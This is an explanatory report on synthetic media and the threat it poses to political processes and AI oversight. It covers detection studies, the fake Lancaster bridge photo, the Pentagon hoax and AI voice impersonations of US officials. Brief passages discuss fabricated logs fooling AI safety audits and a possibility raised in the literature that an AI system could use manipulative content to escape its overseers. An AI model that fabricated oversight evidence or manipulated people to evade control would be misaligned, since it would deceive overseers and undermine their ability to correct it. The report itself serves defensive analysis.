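# Synthetic media as a threat to political processes and to AI oversight

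## What synthetic media is and how it can mislead a decision

Synthetic media is images, audio, video or text that a generative AI model has produced or altered. Much of it deceives nobody, and its users include film-makers, teachers and people who have lost the ability to speak. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did, or shows an event that never happened to a real person or place. Voters, officials, courts, regulators and the people who check AI companies all make decisions based on recordings and documents that they did not make themselves. Deepfakes can mislead them, and so can generated text, such as a letter from a citizen who does not exist.

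The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual content made with face-swapping software. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed how 826 academic papers use the word. Of the 659 papers that defined it, 95% described transferring one person's identity onto another, and nearly as many assumed an intent to deceive. People also use the word for media that isn't meant to mislead. *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a primer from CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, mentions a 2019 deepfake video in which the footballer David Beckham speaks nine languages to spread facts about malaria. A "cheap fake" needs no advanced tools and can be as simple as an old photograph with a new caption. Many of the fact-checkers whose views CNTI reports worry more about cheap fakes than about deepfakes.

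### How generation works and what it costs

Many current image generators are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to real pictures step by step, and the model learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by a written description. Video models do this for a whole run of frames and must keep faces, light and movement consistent between them. Older face-swapping tools mostly relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and the competition improves both. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* and point out that text-to-video lets forgers fabricate an event, where they once had to tamper with a recording of one. Forgers usually finish by blending, compressing and re-encoding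 the file, which hides many of the obvious traces.

A voice clone is a model of one person's voice, made from a recording, that can speak any text. The software extracts the speaker's distinctive features, such as pitch and accent, and generates new speech with them. Synthetic text comes from large language models, which write one fragment of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far.

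Making synthetic media can take little source material, money or time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 voices, each from a speaker's recorded responses to two prompts. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of speech per person and produced clones that could sound as real as human voices. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the man who made the audio earned $150 for it and used a service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the calls later faced a $6 million fine. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim,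 2025) reports that one video model, LTX-Video, can generate five seconds of footage in two seconds on a single data-centre processor.

### How well people spot it

People who know they are looking for fakes do somewhat better than chance on average, but often no better than chance on fakes from the best generators.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people can tell real photographs from generated ones, using the kind of pictures people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had an AI model describe 200 real photographs, fed the descriptions to six image generators, and kept every image that came out. Then they showed 136 people without special training ten real and ten generated pictures each. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, participants were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 93% of the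 images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, about the rate expected from guessing. The fastest fifth of the answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, presumably because people spend longer on the pictures they find hard to judge.

Results for video are similar. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half made by generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right but had expected to get 59%. In the smaller experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, 87 viewers classified 60% of clips correctly overall, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. They also mistook real nature footage for AI-generated video about half the time.

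A voice clone can be tested on whether it passes for a human being and on whether it passes for a particular person. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners recognised a clone as AI about 61% of the time. Other listeners in the same study, who did not know that AI was involved, judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in roughly 80% of cases. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran the same kind of matching test with 1,290 listeners, who judged the two to be the same person 59% of the time. That is only ten points below the 69% rate at which they matched two genuine recordings of one speaker, which was probably low because the clips came from different interviews and podcasts.

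Some studies have found that people can detect synthetic media. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 people averaged 85.2% accuracy on portraits from the generators of July 2025, although among phone users accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found performance significantly above chance on both faces and voices. In contrast, listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) were right about scam-call recordings only 37.5% of the time. The exact number deserves little weight, because the same paper estimates that listeners had almost no ability to tell AI recordings from human ones, which should produce a score near 50%.

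Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people's accuracy at identifying synthetic media clusters around chance, with voices the easiest to identify, then images, then text. Only eight of the 34 estimates were clearly above 50%. But Ramos treated each participant as a single observation, regardless of how many items they judged, which makes small studies look less conclusive than they are. It is therefore safer to call people's detection unreliable than to say it is no better than chance.

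Laboratory tests may overstate how well people detect synthetic media, because participants in most of these tests know that some of the items are fake. In one small experiment that Ramos covers, people who had been told that their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had not been told. The scores may also be too high because the generators in these studies are now about a year old or older. However, the tests may understate detection in other ways because they remove context, whereas in daily life a person can ask who sent a recording and why. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that some AI models now outperform young adults at this task, but people on a live phone call usually have only their own hearing to rely on.

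### The path from a fake to a decision

These percentages don't measure how likely a fake is to change what an institution does. For that to happen, the fake has to reach the institution through some channel, someone has to judge it and either check it or fail to, and someone has to act on it.

Suppose an accounts clerk gets a voice message from the finance director ordering an urgent payment to a new supplier. The message could be fake, and so could the evidence the clerk uses to check it. If the clerk asks for an invoice, the forger can generate one, and if the clerk calls the number given in the message, the cloned voice will answer. A forger can also plant a false entry in the supplier file months earlier, so that the clerk compares one fake with another. Where an office accepts submissions from anyone, forgers can overwhelm it with volume, because a reviewer who would examine ten letters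 carefully cannot do the same for ten thousand. The underlying problem, according to Gazis and colleagues, is that generating a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating a file.

A fake only has to be believed until somebody acts on it, and exposing it the next morning does not recover money already sent. Even a timely warning may not undo its effect, judging by the finding stated in the title of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

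Security specialists use the term attack surface for all the points where an outsider can feed material into a decision or a system. A school that lets parents change who collects a child by phone, by email or through an app has three such points. If it stops taking changes by phone, an impostor can no longer call with a cloned voice to make one, but some parents will find the school harder to deal with.

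An out-of-band check confirms a message through a separate channel that its sender did not choose. A grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson begging for bail money can hang up and call the number she has had for him for years. The call takes a few minutes and works no matter how good the voice clone is, provided her grandson answers.

A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that lets anyone check who issued a file and whether it has changed since. Before a phone installs an update, it checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key, which matches the secret one, and refuses the file if the check fails. A signature is one way to secure provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it was changed. It offers no protection if a thief has the secret key, and it does not show whether the contents are true, since a camera can sign a photograph of a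 staged scene.

### Two opposite errors

A person who judges evidence can accept a fake or reject something genuine. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* lists both errors as dangers for courts, and either can cause a miscarriage of justice. Participants in a study by Tan and colleagues made the two errors about equally often, accepting 34.6% of the fakes and rejecting 35.8% of the real photographs. They misjudged 51% of the real receipts.

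Telling people to be more suspicious leads them to miss fewer fakes but reject more genuine media, which is usually a bad trade when fakes are rare. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, 100 of them fake, and its staff judge them as accurately as those participants did. They will catch about 65 fakes and miss 35. They will also reject about 3,540 genuine photographs, so about 98% of the photographs they reject will be real. Staff who expected few fakes would no doubt reject fewer photographs, but they would also miss more fakes.

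Some people also want the second error to happen. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. A politician caught on tape can do this without producing a forgery or anything else, as long as the audience knows that convincing forgeries exist. Publicity about deepfakes, including honest warnings, may therefore make the excuse a little more believable.

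### What AI oversight rests on

AI oversight is the testing, auditing and monitoring that people outside a development team use to judge whether an AI system and its maker are safe. Testers give a model tasks and record what it does. Auditors compare a company's practices with its promises or the law, and monitors track the system once it is in use.

Outsiders seldom have direct access to an AI model. It is a trade secret and runs on computers that the company owns or rents. A tester typically sends questions over a connection that the company provides and gets back whatever the company's servers return. The tester also has to rely on the company to learn whether customers later receive the same model. Much of what an auditor wants to know has already happened. A finished safety test survives only as a report, a log file, some transcripts and the memories of the staff who ran it, and the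 auditor gets all of these from somebody else. The company under review may even have written the standard it is judged against. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

Most of this evidence is text, where human judgement is weakest. Of the 24 results on text that Ramos collected, two were clearly above chance, and neither involved technical documents such as reports or manuscripts. An auditor is therefore unlikely to recognise a generated log by reading it. Comparing the log with other records, such as computing bills and accounts from several employees, helps more, because a false log has to agree with them. Each record that the forger does not control makes this harder. People fabricated paperwork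 long before AI, but a language model can write a thousand plausible entries in the time a person needs for a few.

### Documented harms and feared ones

Fraud with synthetic media is well documented. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums after hearing a voice they took for a relative's. Sexual deepfakes are also documented and overwhelmingly target women and girls. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. The New Hampshire calls show that people have used synthetic media to try to interfere with elections. Tan and colleagues recount a case in which a California court rejected AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised its submission. It is unclear how common any of this is, because most counts come from incident databases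 and many victims keep quiet.

The evidence on political persuasion is weaker. AI-generated content changes people's views in experiments, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence of its effect in real-world settings. The fear that synthetic media will destroy public trust in recordings generally has some reasoning behind it but little measurement. The same is true of the possibility, which their report raises, that an AI system might use manipulative content to escape its overseers.

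No deepfake is publicly known to have defeated an AI safety audit. The absence of known cases offers only limited reassurance, because an audit fooled by a forgery would report nothing wrong, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

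## A fake photograph of a damaged bridge that stopped trains

At 23:23 on Wednesday 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook northern Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in north-west England. Some residents thought a boiler had blown up or a burglar was breaking in, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025), and somebody in a neighbourhood chat asked whether the nuclear power station at Heysham had gone up in flames. Lancashire Police received reports of a loud explosion and sent officers alongside fire and ambulance crews. Nobody reported injuries or damage.

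A picture then began to circulate on social media. It appeared to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its wall collapsed and rubble on the ground. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, became aware of it at about 00:30, a little over an hour after the tremor. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail immediately stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. They found the bridge intact, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00.

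The halt delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland. It probably inconvenienced few people, because the line mostly carries freight and sleeper trains at that hour. Sleepers can make up lost time because they normally run slowly to let passengers rest.

Nobody appears to have publicly identified who made the picture. The British Transport Police knew about the incident but did not investigate. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS still described the origin as unverified and AI generation as suspected in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). On 22 December, a government minister called the image AI-generated, without naming its maker or explaining how anyone had established this. Making the image would have taken little skill. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* points out that anyone can upload a photograph of a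 bridge to a current image editor and ask in plain words for the bridge to look as if it is falling down.

### Why the fake did not need to be believed

Abo Marq's claim that Network Rail fell for a hoax is probably unfair. The minister, Lord Hendy, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the image like a call from a member of the public, as an unconfirmed report that it had to check. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), describes staff slowing or stopping trains and sending people to inspect while others look for confirmation elsewhere. Under that procedure, staff act on a picture they can't rule out, even if they don't believe it.

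Stopping the trains can be the right policy even when the picture is probably fake. Suppose a halt costs C whether or not the bridge is damaged, letting a train run onto a broken bridge costs a much larger amount D, and the chance of real damage is p. Letting the trains run has an expected cost of p × D, so stopping them is cheaper whenever p is greater than C / D. To use invented figures, if a halt costs £50,000 and a disaster costs £50 million, the threshold is 0.1%. A controller who is 99.8% sure that the picture is fake should still stop the trains, because the remaining 0.2% chance of damage is above the threshold.

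Real halts may cost less than that. According to Network Rail figures in Moylan's *Written Question*, delays from trespassing on the railway cost £85.5 million in 2025/26, across 13,921 incidents, or about £6,100 each. Trespass is an imperfect comparison, since some incidents hardly delay anyone and others close a line for hours. But if the Lancaster halt cost about £6,100, the threshold in the example would fall to about 0.012%.

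The calculation is crude. It expresses deaths as money and assumes that stopping the trains prevents the whole loss. It also depends on p, which nobody can estimate precisely at half past midnight. And it leaves out a middle option, since the operator can tell drivers to proceed slowly. Even so, a disaster costs so much more than a short halt that the estimates would have to be badly wrong to change the answer.

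In Lancaster, p was very low before the picture appeared, because British earthquakes of this size generally do no damage, as Wiberg notes in *Recent Earthquake Activity in Silverdale*. How much the picture raised p depends on how often people fake such pictures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tremor like this one shakes a bridge like this one on a million nights. It seriously damages the bridge on ten of them, and on five of those ten somebody sends in a photograph. A prankster sends in a fake on one night in a thousand. The operator would then receive about 1,005 alarming pictures, of which five would be genuine. That is about 0.5%, five times the threshold, so stopping the trains would be right every time, even though about 199 in 200 pictures were fake.

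If image editors became so easy to use that fakes were ten times as common, the operator would receive about 10,005 pictures, with still only five genuine, and the chance that any one picture showed real damage would drop to 0.05%. By the same rule, the operator should then let the trains run, including on the five nights when the bridge really is broken. A steady supply of hoaxes is far more dangerous than the hour and a half wasted by a single hoax, because it can make a genuine warning not worth acting on.

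The earthquake also made the fake photograph more believable by giving people a reason to think the bridge might be damaged. The columnist Oxley argues in *How AI hoaxes could move markets* that such fakes could be particularly dangerous during a real emergency, because information is unclear and rumours take hold quickly.

### The false Pentagon explosion of May 2023

An earlier fake briefly worried investors. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building appeared on Facebook, with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon, the US military headquarters. It soon spread to Twitter accounts with millions of followers. These included the Russian state-controlled network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Bloomberg Feed, an account with no connection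 to Bloomberg News, also posted the picture. It had Twitter's blue tick, which anyone could buy by then.

Just after 10:00, half an hour after the US stock market opened, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3%. The dip lasted about ten minutes. The Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* reported that government bonds and gold, which investors tend to buy when they are frightened, briefly rose. In the Deccan Herald's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*, the market analyst Pat O'Hare said that automated trading systems had probably picked up the false report, but that the fall was small for news that sounded so bad. The timing makes it likely, but not certain, that the picture caused the dip.

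Members of the public raised doubts before officials did. Nick Waters, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed that a fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted a photograph or claimed to have seen the blast. The Arlington County Fire Department then announced that there had been no explosion. According to PolitiFact, local authorities debunked the claim within 20 minutes. RT and ZeroHedge deleted their posts. The lack of other witnesses was the more useful clue, because it would have cast doubt on even a flawless picture. An explosion at the Pentagon on a weekday morning would have had hundreds of witnesses. The same check would have helped less in Lancaster, where few people are likely to look at a railway bridge after midnight.

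A false message can cause this kind of alarm without a picture. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015) reports that share values fell by $136 billion in three minutes as a result. The message was plain text, but it came from an account that traders trusted. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that a visually imperfect image can still cause a harmful error if the recipient defers to its apparent source.

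### Emergency call-outs in 2025 and 2026

Most of the people behind recent emergency hoaxes seem to have wanted amusement or attention. In September 2025, four fire trucks went to a reported lorry fire in Manila and found the lorry undamaged, according to the Daily Tribune's *Firefighters ‘duped’ by AI-generated truck blaze* (2025). The following month, police in Britain and the United States complained about a TikTok prank in which people sent their families AI-generated pictures of a homeless man inside the house. PetaPixel's *‘AI Homeless Man’ Photo Trend on TikTok is Wasting Police Time* (2025) reports that Dorset Police asked people to try to rule out a prank before dialling the emergency number. Police in Yonkers, New York, worried that officers might rush into a home to arrest an intruder who did not exist.

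A picture from South Korea misled officials more seriously. On 8 April 2026, a young wolf named Neukgu dug out of a zoo in the city of Daejeon. A man in his 40s used AI to make a picture of the wolf at a nearby road junction and shared it. According to Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun*, the city government sent residents an emergency text saying that the wolf had gone that way, and search teams moved from the hills to another district. Officials used the picture in briefings, and the news agency AFP distributed it but later withdrew it.

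Police said the picture had delayed the wolf's capture by "as many as nine days", according to *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026), an AFP story published in The Star. This is hard to accept because the wolf was free for nine days in total, so the claim implies that searchers would otherwise have caught him almost immediately. But they saw the real wolf near the zoo during the first night and failed to catch him, as Financial News reported the next day in *Daejeon O-World wolf still not captured* (2026). He then evaded drones and thermal cameras for another week. The picture plausibly delayed the search by some hours at a time when a delay of that length mattered.

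In the same month, a man in Qinghai, China, generated a picture of himself in the Yellow River to make his wife think he was attempting suicide. Police launched a full-scale search and later detained him, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026). The picture only had to convince his wife, who had good reason to call for help before examining it.

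False reports of two fires drew smaller responses than the bridge photograph. In one case, in January 2026, a fake picture of Orlando West High School in Soweto, South Africa, in flames spread online. *AI-generated photo of Orlando West High School burning, causes outrage* (Stark, 2026) reports that a radio station asked Johannesburg's emergency services about the picture, and staff went to the school to check. *Fake AI image sparks false school fire alarm in Orlando* (The Citizen, 2026) instead repeats an allegation that a youngster sent the picture directly to the emergency services.

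The more recent fake dates from 31 October 2026 in Bayannur, Inner Mongolia, China. A resident surnamed Niu photographed a real hospital, added a fire with an AI tool in a phone app, and posted the result to attract views. *拍张医院照片用AI修成“火灾现场”，一网民因散布谣言被查* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police confirmed there was no fire, quickly traced Niu and opened a case. It does not mention fire engines going to the hospital, so the known harm is some police time and an unmeasured amount of worry among people who saw the post.

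Reports of these incidents describe delays, wasted journeys and fear, and none attributes a death or serious injury to the fake. They probably undercount hoaxes that a dispatcher can dismiss with one phone call, because journalists don't hear about them. They would also miss an ambulance that arrived late somewhere else because its crew was answering a false alarm.

### What defends against such alarms

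Inspecting the picture more closely is of limited help. Naomi Owusu, who runs a live-publishing company, listed several flaws in the Lancaster image, including unnaturally strong light and a missing metal fence, but said none of them proved it was fake. A controller with a threshold of 0.1% needs something close to proof, and neither visual inspection nor automatic detectors reliably provide it.

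Faster physical checks help more. If the cost of a halt is proportional to its length, cutting the inspection from 90 minutes to nine reduces the invented £50,000 cost to £5,000, and the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The operator can again afford to stop trains for every alarming picture, even in the example where fakes are ten times as common, so it will not miss the five genuine ones.

Cameras and sensors already on the bridge are the quickest check, and they are out-of-band because the person who sent the picture does not control them. Lord Hendy listed CCTV, structural monitoring systems and reports from train drivers among Network Rail's tools, but he did not say which of them covered Carlisle Bridge that night. Engineers still took about an hour and a half to clear the line. Equipment costs money to install and maintain on every structure a prankster might choose, and a camera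 may show little in the dark. A sensible operator would start with the bridges where a halt is most expensive or an inspector takes longest to arrive.

The public needs a different remedy, one official source that people already know and can consult. The Arlington fire department was that source in 2023. Good Morning America (2025) reported that police in Bellaire, Texas, did the same in November 2025, when a fake picture of a burning high school spread after a refrigerant leak set off the school's fire alarm. A correction is easy to publish once officials have checked the facts. In Daejeon they had not checked, and the city's own emergency text spread the error. Forgers can also use an official name. CJDC-TV's *Be wary of AI-generated wildfire images, B.C. officials warn* (2026) describes a generated picture of a helicopter beside a smoke plume that was falsely attributed to British Columbia's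 wildfire service, which had to disown it on Facebook.

Many authorities also rely on punishment. South Korean police arrested the maker of the wolf picture for obstructing official duties by deception. Wu and colleagues report that Chinese authorities detained someone who had published a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post was labeled as AI-generated. Johannesburg's emergency services have threatened hoaxers with legal action.

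The objection to penalties is that they don't reach people the police cannot find. Nobody has publicly identified who made the Lancaster and Pentagon pictures, which did the most to disrupt transport and markets. Most of the people police caught had made little effort to hide. The man in Qinghai sent a picture of himself to his wife, and police in Daejeon compared the wolf picture with CCTV footage from the area, then checked the suspect's upload history. Penalties may still be worthwhile, because bored pranksters seem to cause many of these alarms and some would presumably stop if they expected to be arrested. Somebody who wanted to profit from a falling share price, or to draw fire crews away before starting a real fire, would take more care to stay anonymous.

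## The cloned voice of a US secretary of state

Network Rail stopped its trains because the bridge picture might have been real. An impostor who wants information or money usually has to be more convincing, because the target must believe the message enough to answer it.

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The name looked like the government email address of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The address didn't work, according to an NBC News report cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, but Signal lets users choose any display name.

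The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that at least two of the five received voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice, and one received a text inviting them to talk on Signal. These details come from a cable that the State Department sent to all its embassies and consulates on 3 July, suggesting that staff warn their outside contacts. The department thought the impostor was probably after "access to information or accounts".

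The department did not name a suspect or the five recipients, and the messages are not public. An official quoted in Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace disagreed, telling Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*, that the attempt was well made but reached its targets at the wrong moment. Outsiders can't settle this without hearing the recordings. The official had a reason to play the incident down, and Darktrace sells protection against such attacks.

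Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, had used a deepfake of himself to ask a question at a hearing that March. In a letter to Rubio published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), he asked what the messages contained and whether the department had an official procedure for judging if a message from a foreign official was authentic. The department does not appear to have published a reply.

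### Susie Wiles and Ben Cardin

A few weeks before the Rubio messages, the Wall Street Journal reported that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, in texts and calls to senators, governors and business leaders. Wiles said somebody had hacked the contacts in her personal phone. Some people who took the calls heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated.

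Several things gave the impostor away. In Journal passages reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump's Chief of Staff* (2025), lawmakers describe being asked questions about Trump that the real Wiles could have answered and, in one case, being asked for a cash transfer. The messages came from a different number, and they often had broken grammar and were more formal than hers. Some arrived while she was travelling in the Middle East with Trump. Some recipients still engaged with the impostor before Wiles warned them.

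Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, faced a more elaborate fake in September 2024. His office received an email asking for a video call, apparently from Dmytro Kuleba, who had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister two weeks earlier. According to a notice from the Senate's security office, which Punchbowl News and the New York Times reported, the man on the screen looked and sounded like the Kuleba Cardin had met before. But he asked politically charged questions about the coming US election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

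A live video call is harder to fake than a voicemail, because the impostor has to respond to whatever the other person says. The responses seem to have given this impostor away, since the picture and voice apparently raised no suspicion. In the Wiles case too, recipients described clues other than the sound of her voice. Nobody has said publicly whether the Rubio recipients were suspicious before the department's warning or, if they were, why.

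These cases are probably not typical. An official who recognises an impostor can report the attempt, but one who reveals confidential information to a convincing voice may never learn of the mistake. The public record therefore over-represents failed attempts, except where money goes missing, because someone has to account for the loss.

### Warnings, new incidents and arrests

The FBI warned in May 2025 that people posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. After some friendly conversation, the impostor would suggest moving to another app and send a link that could give access to the target's account. An attacker who controls one account can more easily attack others, because it contains real contacts who trust the owner. When the warning came out, the FBI did not immediately answer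 questions about how many people had received messages or who was behind them, according to techpartner.news' *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*.

By December the FBI had dated the activity back to at least 2023. Its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) adds officials' relatives and acquaintances to the list of targets. The impostors discussed trade policy, offered meetings with the president or told people they were being considered for a company board. Then they asked for a passport copy, a wire transfer, an introduction to someone else, or a code that would let them copy the target's contact list. The earlier start date may mean that investigators found older cases or began counting a wider range of incidents as one campaign.

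Someone, possibly the same person, impersonated Wiles again in 2026. Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister on 20 July, exchanged a few texts with the impersonator before growing suspicious and reporting it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026). His embassy in Washington alerted the White House, which told NOTUS that the incident was unrelated to the hacking of Wiles's devices (*UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*). Officials called the messages insignificant but did not release them. None of the reports mentions a cloned voice.

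Impostors have also reached senior officials without a cloned voice. In 2018, Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with a man claiming to be the prime minister of Armenia, and they discussed Vladimir Putin and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Johnson may not have known the prime minister's voice, and voice cloning matters most when the target knows the voice being imitated. Similarly, when Signal warned its users in March 2026 that hackers were targeting officials, Pia Hüsch, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, described the method as "fairly basic" phishing in *Signal issues scam warning to users after hackers target officials* (RUSI, 2026).

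Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over the Rubio, Wiles or Cardin impersonations, but on 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men accused of using AI to imitate chief executives and lawyers and make companies wire about $129 million. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that police arrested two of them in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, and that extradition requests are pending. The callers often targeted accounting departments, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). The charges have not been proven. Prosecutors call the technology "super intelligence" and do not name the tools, so it is hard to tell how much the imitated voices and faces contributed.

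Mexico's security ministry announced five arrests on 8 October 2026 over an alleged extortion network that used cloned voices. Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) names the alleged leader as Luis Miranda Contreras, who was treasurer of the state of Michoacán in 2012 and 2013. The other four were his wife, two children and a bodyguard. According to Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026), the group posed as officials of the presidency and the Supreme Court and asked politicians and businesspeople for money, jobs and contracts. El Imparcial's *Cae Luis Miranda Contreras, exfuncionario de Michoacán, junto con su esposa* (2026) adds that they backed up the cloned voices with written messages and official logos. An AFP story in the Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that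 used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), instead describes the impersonated officials as the victims of the extortion. The Mexican version makes more sense, since a clone of an official's voice is of little use for deceiving that same official.

### Why impersonations succeed or fail

Goldman reports that 15 to 30 seconds of speech is enough for commercial cloning services. A secretary of state produces hours of it in public every month and can't realistically avoid doing so. Listeners usually mistake a good clone for the person it copies, so officials who know Rubio's voice can't rely on that familiarity to detect a fake.

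People are less likely to check the identity of someone in authority. An accounts clerk may not want to ask the chief executive to prove who he is, and a new prime minister may not want to start out with the White House by doubting its chief of staff. Burnham had been in office for less than a month and was trying to build good relations with Trump, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). New office-holders are probably easier targets because they expect messages from unfamiliar numbers and don't yet know how their counterparts write.

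An impostor who rushes his target leaves less time for checking, but he gives himself away if he pushes too hard. The false Kuleba might have gone undetected for longer if he had not insisted on an answer about missiles. The FBI describes a slower approach that avoids this mistake, in which the impostor starts with small talk and makes the request later.

The impostor also needs a channel where nobody checks identity. Signal encrypts messages so that outsiders can't read them, but it doesn't check that account holders are who they claim to be. Two users can compare a code called a safety number to confirm that nobody is intercepting their conversation, but this helps only if they have already confirmed each other's identity. The Week's *AI scammer fakes Rubio messages to top officials* notes that the app was popular in the Trump administration, which also made a Signal message from Rubio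 plausible.

Impersonators can also get officials' phone numbers without much difficulty. Around the time of the Burnham incident, Politico found the British defence secretary's number online, according to RUSI's *UK defense secretary's phone number found online* (2026).

Finally, impostors can try many times. Suppose each target has a 2% chance of falling for a message, independently of the others. An impostor has about a 10% chance of fooling at least one person after contacting five, and a 64% chance after contacting 50. The real figures are unknown, and the targets are not independent, because the first one to notice can warn the rest. Still, five failures would be little evidence of how the next fifty attempts will go. A fast warning is therefore valuable, but the State Department's cable went out more than two weeks after the Signal account appeared.

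### Checking who is calling

The FBI advises officials to look for distorted hands in videos and to listen closely to tone and word choice. It also concedes that a clone and a real voice "can sound nearly identical", so this advice is unlikely to help much against a good fake.

Its better advice is to find a number for the person independently and call it, which is an out-of-band check. Cardin's office and the British embassy did something similar when they contacted the State Department and the White House, but only after the conversations had taken place. Checking first costs little. If an office receives 2,000 requests by phone a year and spends six minutes confirming each, that takes 200 hours. At $50 an hour, this costs $10,000 a year, which is worth paying even if it prevents a $1 million loss only once in a century.

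A call back can fail if the number is wrong. The FBI warned in July 2026 about scammers who pose as its own staff and build copies of official websites, and such a site could list a false phone number. Offices therefore need a directory prepared in advance and kept up to date. The check also fails if the impostor controls the real person's phone. After the Burnham exchange, British officials feared this had happened to Wiles, according to Mediaite's *UK Prime Minister Duped Into Messaging Someone Pretending to be Susie Wiles*. Checking through a second route, such as an aide or an embassy switchboard, guards against this but takes longer.

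An agreed code word works even when the caller is using an unfamiliar phone. The FBI suggests one for families, and setting it up takes only a conversation. Code words are harder to manage in government. Twenty officials who want a separate word for each pair need 190 words, while one careless official can expose a single word shared by all twenty. Anyone who overhears the word can use it, so the group should change it after each use on an insecure line. People also forget a word they have needed only once in three years, most likely when they are frightened, and an impostor could exploit any exception made for callers who forget.

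### Closing channels

An office can give impersonators fewer ways to reach it by refusing to do business on channels where it can't establish who is speaking. Callbacks and code words leave every channel open and depend on a busy person remembering to use them.

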